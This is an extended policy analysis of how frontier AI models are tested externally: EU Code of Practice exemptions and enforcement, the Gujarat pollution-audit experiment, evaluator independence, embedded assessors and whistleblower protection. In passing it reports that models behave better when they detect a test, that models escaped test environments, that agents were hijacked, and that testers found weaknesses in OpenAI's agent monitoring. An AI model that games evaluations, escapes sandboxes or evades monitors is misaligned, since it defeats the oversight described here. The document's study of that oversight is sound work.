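With two exemptions, the Code also requires a developer to have independent outside evaluators test the model, and to give them the same standard of access and time as the developer's own team.

The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of the specific danger, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. This is sensible, because outsiders would learn little from testing a slightly smaller copy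 of a model they had already examined.

To use the exemption, a developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its design. Companies typically have such knowledge only about their own models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That makes the exemption harder to use than G42's rule, which requires only public benchmark scores.

The choice of reference model is a weakness, however. Any model that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can qualify without an assessment under the Code, if the developer knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI's o3 was on the market by then, and critics thought OpenAI had been too lenient in judging it. This exemption matters less as new models surpass o3, but a second problem will last longer. Suppose outsiders test model A, and the developer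 then releases a slightly stronger model B without outside testing. If B can be the reference for C, and C for D, the developer could move well beyond A in small steps without any outside testing of the later models. A newer reference model must have gone through the full assessment, but the text doesn't make clear whether B qualifies without an outside test.

The second exemption applies if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one. The Code's example of a reasonable search is a public call open for 20 business days. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and Karnofsky gave the shortage as a reason for Anthropic's late start on outside review. But a developer that wanted its search to fail could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. It would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judged the risk, although it would decide by how much.

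After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A developer that ran a weak test before launch therefore risks being caught, though the similarity exemption can apply to this requirement too. The developer chooses the outside evaluators who test before release, so their independence also matters.

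### Can it still read the results leniently?

Under the Code, the developer decides how much risk is too much, which sound testing and honest reporting don't settle. It must define its own levels of risk, called tiers, and explain why staying within them is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based mainly on what the model can do.

Suppose two companies run the same excellent biology test, and both models score 55%. The first company must add safeguards because it set its limit at 50%, while the second can release its model as it is because it set its limit at 70%. Both limits are measurable, and both companies have tested well. The AI Office could object to the second company's reasons for choosing 70%, but it couldn't cite a required number because the Code doesn't set one.

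Developers have been vague about this in the past. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The standard was demanding for such a young field, and the paper scored documents rather than conduct. Still, the results suggest that most companies weren't setting the measurable tiers that the Code requires.

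OpenAI may still fall short of the Code. Signatories have to define tiers for the four dangers the Code lists by name, and can't substitute other criteria. One of the four is harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines no tiers for it. The full version that OpenAI must give the AI Office might contain them.

Developers must also include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, later improvements to the model and people getting around safeguards. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", which constrains developers very little. Anthropic had already given up a fixed buffer because the company couldn't measure it, and the drafters would have had the same problem with any number they chose.

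The better protection is the Model Report, in which developers must justify in detail why they accept the risk, describe the margin, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. That list is close to what Reed and colleagues found missing from companies' reports in 2025, and giving it to the regulator before or soon after release makes it harder to loosen the standard for acceptable risk later. Even so, of the three routes around a safety commitment, the Code leaves lenient interpretation the most open.

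### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers had a year before the Commission could enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

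The AI Office used its powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler describes the office's approach before enforcement began as very cooperative.

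Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The other covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluations. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer. If the answers are inadequate, the office can run its own evaluation of the model.

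In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, linked formal requests to incidents in which models had escaped from their test environments. A Commission spokesperson said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure environments to test such models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

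Those environments could matter more than the size of the fines. Fines encourage good testing only if someone can tell a good test from a weak one, and an office that can rerun a test will do that much better than one that only reads reports. The office will need skilled people for this. In July 2025, the chairs called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and complained that its employees were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments at the frontier. The office now has a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser and a tool for whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But a request for information comes before any formal proceedings, so the first requests don't show whether the office would punish a company for a poor test.

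### Objections to writing the standard down

Critics worry that fixed rules will soon be out of date. The drafters responded mainly by fixing very few numbers. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped specific performance targets and strengthened reporting duties instead. The "state of the art" standard also rises as methods improve. The chairs also recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

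This answer helps, but it makes the standard less certain. A developer can't be sure in advance that its test is good enough, and an official can't point to a clear rule that it broke. Two years is also a long time in this field. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year, AI agents went from reliably doing some ten-minute coding tasks to reliably doing some half-hour ones. They add that testing before release has become harder because models more often detect that they are being tested. A developer could therefore follow the Code faithfully, use the best available method and still miss a dangerous ability.

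Another objection is that the rules burden small firms. The Code lets smaller companies give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. It rightly doesn't exempt them from evaluating their models, because a dangerous model is no safer when a small company makes it. A firm that can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations can probably afford some testing too. The burden would become a more serious problem if the compute threshold stayed where it is and hundreds of ordinary models crossed it.

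Rules can also encourage companies to do exactly what is written and no more. Like the mattress makers who didn't have to test for poisonous smoke, an AI developer might schedule exactly 20 business days and test only the four listed dangers. The drafters tried to prevent this by requiring "open-ended testing" for unexpected behaviour and a search for risks beyond the list. They also wrote that the Code should be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. That gives the AI Office grounds to reject a test that meets the wording but was never likely to find anything, though the Office would have to be willing to reject one from a large company that can show it completed every step.

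## Outside testers: the Gujarat audit experiment and frontier AI

A regulator that doubts a developer's test can rerun it or rely on an independent check. Other industries have relied on private auditors for decades, and the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. A field experiment on factory pollution in India tested the effects of changing that arrangement.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

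In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for industrial plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state's Pollution Control Board. The rules were strict on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

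*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how, in practice, plants could shop for a lenient auditor, so audit firms benefited from a reputation for leniency. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably reported readings they had not taken. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

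Working with the board, the economists tried a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the old system, and the rest got four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the work and left a modest profit.
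- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The new system cut that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

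The plants in the new system also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), mostly through reductions at the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. They also explain why the changes might depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a lenient firm would keep winning business despite the repeat checks. Without the checks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. Random assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

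Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in other sectors. One important difference is that AI evaluations are harder to check. A second visit to a factory can roughly confirm a pollution reading, but two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. AI testing does share one difficulty with the audits. Plants knew the date of each audit and could run more cleanly that day, much as a model may behave better when it detects a test.

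### Who tests the models, and on whose terms

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers ran 68% of them internally. The same few outside testers kept appearing, and some received money from the developers they helped evaluate.

METR, one of the best-known outside testers, can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page, and takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. However, the companies let it use their products without paying for all the computing power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR has disclosed that this arrangement and its work on nonpublic models give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

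METR's publication terms vary by project. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Each company decided which of its nonpublic evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the report.

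The UK AI Security Institute has used public money to build up its testing team since November 2023. It and its US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both tested OpenAI's models under agreements that the company calls voluntary (*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. When its testers combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI itself, about half of their attempts to take over the computer systems the agent was using succeeded.

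| | METR | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it tests a model | The developer | The developer, by voluntary agreement | The developer, by voluntary agreement |
| Who pays | Donors, with some free computing from developers | The British government | The US government |
| Access before release | Varies by project | Early access by agreement | Early access by agreement |
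| Publication | Usually, with limits on nonpublic information | Publishes some results | No general duty to publish |
| Can a finding stop a release? | No | No | No |

When the British institute defeated GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards, for example, OpenAI still judged them sufficient.

Outside testers often get less time than they want. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra in five business days, then reduced the scope of its work and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

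Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage cap. They may then be unable to give the model many attempts or long tasks. Their independence does not prevent this under-elicitation, and the developer can cite a weak test by a respected outsider in its system card.

Of the Gujarat trial's reforms, AI testing has made the most progress on payment, because donors and governments fund some of the main testers. But nobody assigns testers to developers at random, routinely repeats a sample of their work or pays them more for accurate results. Outsiders can repeat some tests once a model is public, but that is too late to affect the release, and they usually lack access to the helpful-only version.

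### What companies did with the findings

Gujarat's board could fine or close a plant over a bad reading. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of how companies and governments had responded to bad results from AI evaluations. Their paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations released between March 2023 and August 2026.

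The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the developer, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

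A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without crediting the tester, would count as not having responded. The true response rate is probably higher than 14%, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. The rate can look higher where records are fuller. In the gpt-oss review, for example, OpenAI acted on half of the recommendations.

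Governments did little with the findings either. The study found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. In Gujarat, by contrast, plants presumably cut their emissions because they expected the board to act on honest reports. More accurate testing of AI models may change developers' behaviour much less if nobody has to act on the results.

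### Why a tester might go easy

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." He thinks this dependence leads to short testing periods and limited access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

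A tester in this position could help the developer without falsifying anything, by accepting a narrower question, describing a result in softer language or leaving out a complaint about access. A developer can also favour lenient testers without punishing a strict one, by inviting someone else next time.

Reputation, however, gives nonprofit testers a reason to be critical, because one that seems too friendly to the companies may lose donors, staff and its standing with journalists and officials. METR's record suggests that this has some effect. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it wrote of the section on automated research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that a survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size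 and the way Anthropic had framed it. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. That objection also weakens Anthropic's use of a staff survey to place Claude Opus 4.6 below its AI research threshold.

Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months after the original review came out, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. This case involves one company and one unusually well-funded tester. A smaller group might reasonably expect worse treatment, and the record doesn't include testers that developers never invited.

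A purely self-interested tester would compare two risks. Suppose it would lose future access worth *A* with probability *a* if it reported honestly. If it wrote a soft report, outsiders would expose it with probability *e*, and it would lose reputation worth *R*. Honesty is the better choice if *eR* is greater than *aA*. Repeat checks encourage honesty by raising *e*. If someone rechecked a random 20% of results, as in Gujarat, a tester that softened ten of them would escape every check only about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

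Using several testers at once can have the same effect, but only if they examine the same thing. If one group tests biology and another tests whether the model deceives people, neither can catch the other's mistakes.

Public funding solves the problem of money but not of access, since a government institute with no legal powers also needs the developer's permission. Governments may also have other reasons to be lenient. Donald Trump called off the signing of an earlier order on AI testing because he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

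*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a more basic objection to outside testing, which is that it lets companies continue until a third party shows that a model is dangerous, when companies should have to show that it is safe. The paper points out that the British institute itself says its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. The objection is strong where a company may proceed unless testers object. It has less force where a developer must apply safeguards unless the evidence rules the danger out, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required, because an inconclusive test would then count against release.

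### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Besides examining a finished model, an embedded evaluator can follow training, read internal documents and ask staff why they skipped something.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic to sell AI tools to companies. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation work directly, while the nonprofits it was negotiating with would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. The Accenture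 arrangement is close to Gujarat's old system in that the company being assessed chooses and pays its evaluator, but it adds a commercial tie that the factories' auditors may not have had.

METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is considerably stronger. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to them without revealing what was redacted. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

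Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so the evaluator working on the danger that triggered Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards currently has the weakest right to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

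OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on 16 November. METR and Apollo Research had tested its models before. The others are Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire, a laboratory that examines the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail:

- Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.
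- OpenAI must approve the staff members and decides on each request for further access.
- Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other nonpublic information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report without redactions.

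Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". It will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will at least know what Transluce couldn't examine, whereas Gujarat's auditors had no reason to disclose the limits of their own audits.

Apollo's four-month assessment has other limits. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, and it selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;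 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat, where they could see what employees tell each other. In the same article, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz's verdict in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) seems the fairest. He thinks OpenAI voluntarily commissioned valuable work from credible partners, but that the result still falls short of what Altman promised.

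For safety commitments, what the assessors study may be a bigger limitation than how much access they have. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four assessors will study whether models act against their developers' intentions, whether OpenAI's monitoring would notice, and how good its tests for such behaviour are. These questions are important, especially after the Hugging Face attack, but none of the announced tasks is to check the biology and cybersecurity evaluations that decide whether a model is High or Critical. The assessors also have different tasks, so they mostly don't repeat each other's checks.

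Little of this had produced results by December 2026. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were due to begin early that month. METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but the first appeared five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, so much of that work probably came before the announcement. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. Anthropic's partnerships with groups other than METR were at an early stage.

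### The White House accord and the state laws

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. Among other things, each company promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on its safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and each company picks its own auditor. OpenAI has presented its embedded assessors as a way to meet this commitment, so the accord may have had some effect. However, Altman had already made his broader pledge before the signing.

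Separately, Trump signed an order in June asking developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration finished its framework for testing these models by the beginning of August but had not published it by mid-September, when CBS News reported on it. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part.

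Thirty days would be much better than the four days SecureBio had, and a government tester doesn't depend on developers for money. But outsiders can't judge a test whose standard is secret. If a reviewer found that a model exceeded the developer's own threshold, the public might never learn of it, and the developer would be as free as before to interpret the evidence differently.

State law could make outside audits compulsory, but Illinois's audit law doesn't require them until 2028. California's measure is a registry of auditors. In Gujarat, the board certified every audit team and false reports were still common, which suggests that a list of approved auditors achieves little by itself.

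In both states, the more important questions are who picks the auditor and who sets the fee. If the developer does both, the law would create a steady market in which auditors compete for the developer's business, and they could start competing by being lenient. A state could instead charge developers a levy, assign auditors from the list and pay a second team to repeat some of the work. Random assignment might be hard with so few qualified groups, but a state could still choose the auditor itself and do some rotation, even with a short list.

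### Testing a model and auditing a company

An outside test measures what a model can do, while an audit checks whether the company did what its framework promised. An audit therefore depends more on records, dates and interviews than on access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate and their practices meet relevant standards. It notes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than financial statements, consumer products and food.

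A developer could pass either kind of check and fail the other. Outsiders might find a model harmless even though the company skipped every test it promised. An auditor might confirm that the company followed its framework exactly, but the framework might have allowed a test too weak to find anything.

| Way of avoiding the commitment | Outside test of the model | Audit of the company | What a developer could still do |
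|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the test | Helps only if the developer hands over the model | Shows that a promised test is missing | Classify the model as exempt |
| Test late | Helps if it happens before release | Compares the dates of tests and releases | Use the model internally for months |
| Test weakly | A higher independent score exposes the weakness | Checks the elicitation against what the company promised | Give outsiders too little time or access |
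| Read the results leniently | Gives a second opinion on the evidence | Checks whether the company kept to a threshold set in advance | Write a vague threshold |

An audit protects against skipped and late tests better than outside testing does. An auditor can ask for a complete list of the company's models, while a tester usually sees only the model the developer chooses to submit. Models can do harm before release, as Apollo Research's head, Marius Hobbhahn, also argues, so auditors need to see how a company decides which internal models to test.

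An independent test is the better protection against weak testing, provided the tester can put in at least as much effort as the developer. That much effort is becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying details of unknown software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

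Neither check fully prevents lenient readings, because the company wrote the framework that sets the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims and add independence. Under most voluntary arrangements, the developer also decides when they are appropriate. However, Anthropic's policy requires outside review in one specified case, and signatories of the European Code must generally let outsiders test their models before release.

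### Secrets, and who can keep them

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders see. Training details are valuable to competitors, and some safety findings would help criminals. Evaluators often work with several companies at once, and Anthropic keeps model architecture from METR's embedded team for this reason, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough case. METR also keeps the team's work from its researchers on other projects, including those who work with Anthropic.

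Outside testing also carries a real security risk. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. A small nonprofit holding the secrets of four leading developers would be an attractive target. Embedding evaluators at the company, where they work on site with its hardware, removes much of this risk.

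Testers need some secrecy as well, because a developer that sees the questions in advance could train a model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need confidentiality for evaluators to get enough access to proprietary systems.

Secrecy becomes a problem when the developer alone decides what counts as a secret. The fact that matters most for judging a risk may also be commercially sensitive, and a company could use that sensitivity as a reason to hide it. The METR and Transluce agreements limit this by letting the evaluator say publicly that a redaction went too far or affected its conclusions. Transluce's full report also goes to the board committee, whose members can check whether the redactions protect a real secret or only spare the company embarrassment. A regulator could check this more independently.

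### Employees who know about a skipped test

Even an embedded evaluator may not think to ask about a test that didn't happen. The employees who expected to run the test are the most likely to know that it didn't.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But employees who believe Balesni's account may keep quiet even if it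 is inaccurate, and assessors who can interview only pre-approved staff will have difficulty finding out what the others know.

California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing serious AI risks who have reasonable grounds to report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. The protection covers reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. The act doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells one about a skipped test may have less protection than one who tells the government.

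The protection also depends on what the company promised. If its framework required the test, skipping it would probably violate SB 53, and an employee could report that without knowing anything about the model's abilities. If the framework exempted the model, the employee would need reasonable grounds to believe that it posed a specific and substantial danger, and the skipped test might have been the only way to get those grounds. A law could close this gap by also protecting employees who report that nobody has tested a model and letting them tell an accredited evaluator as well as the state.
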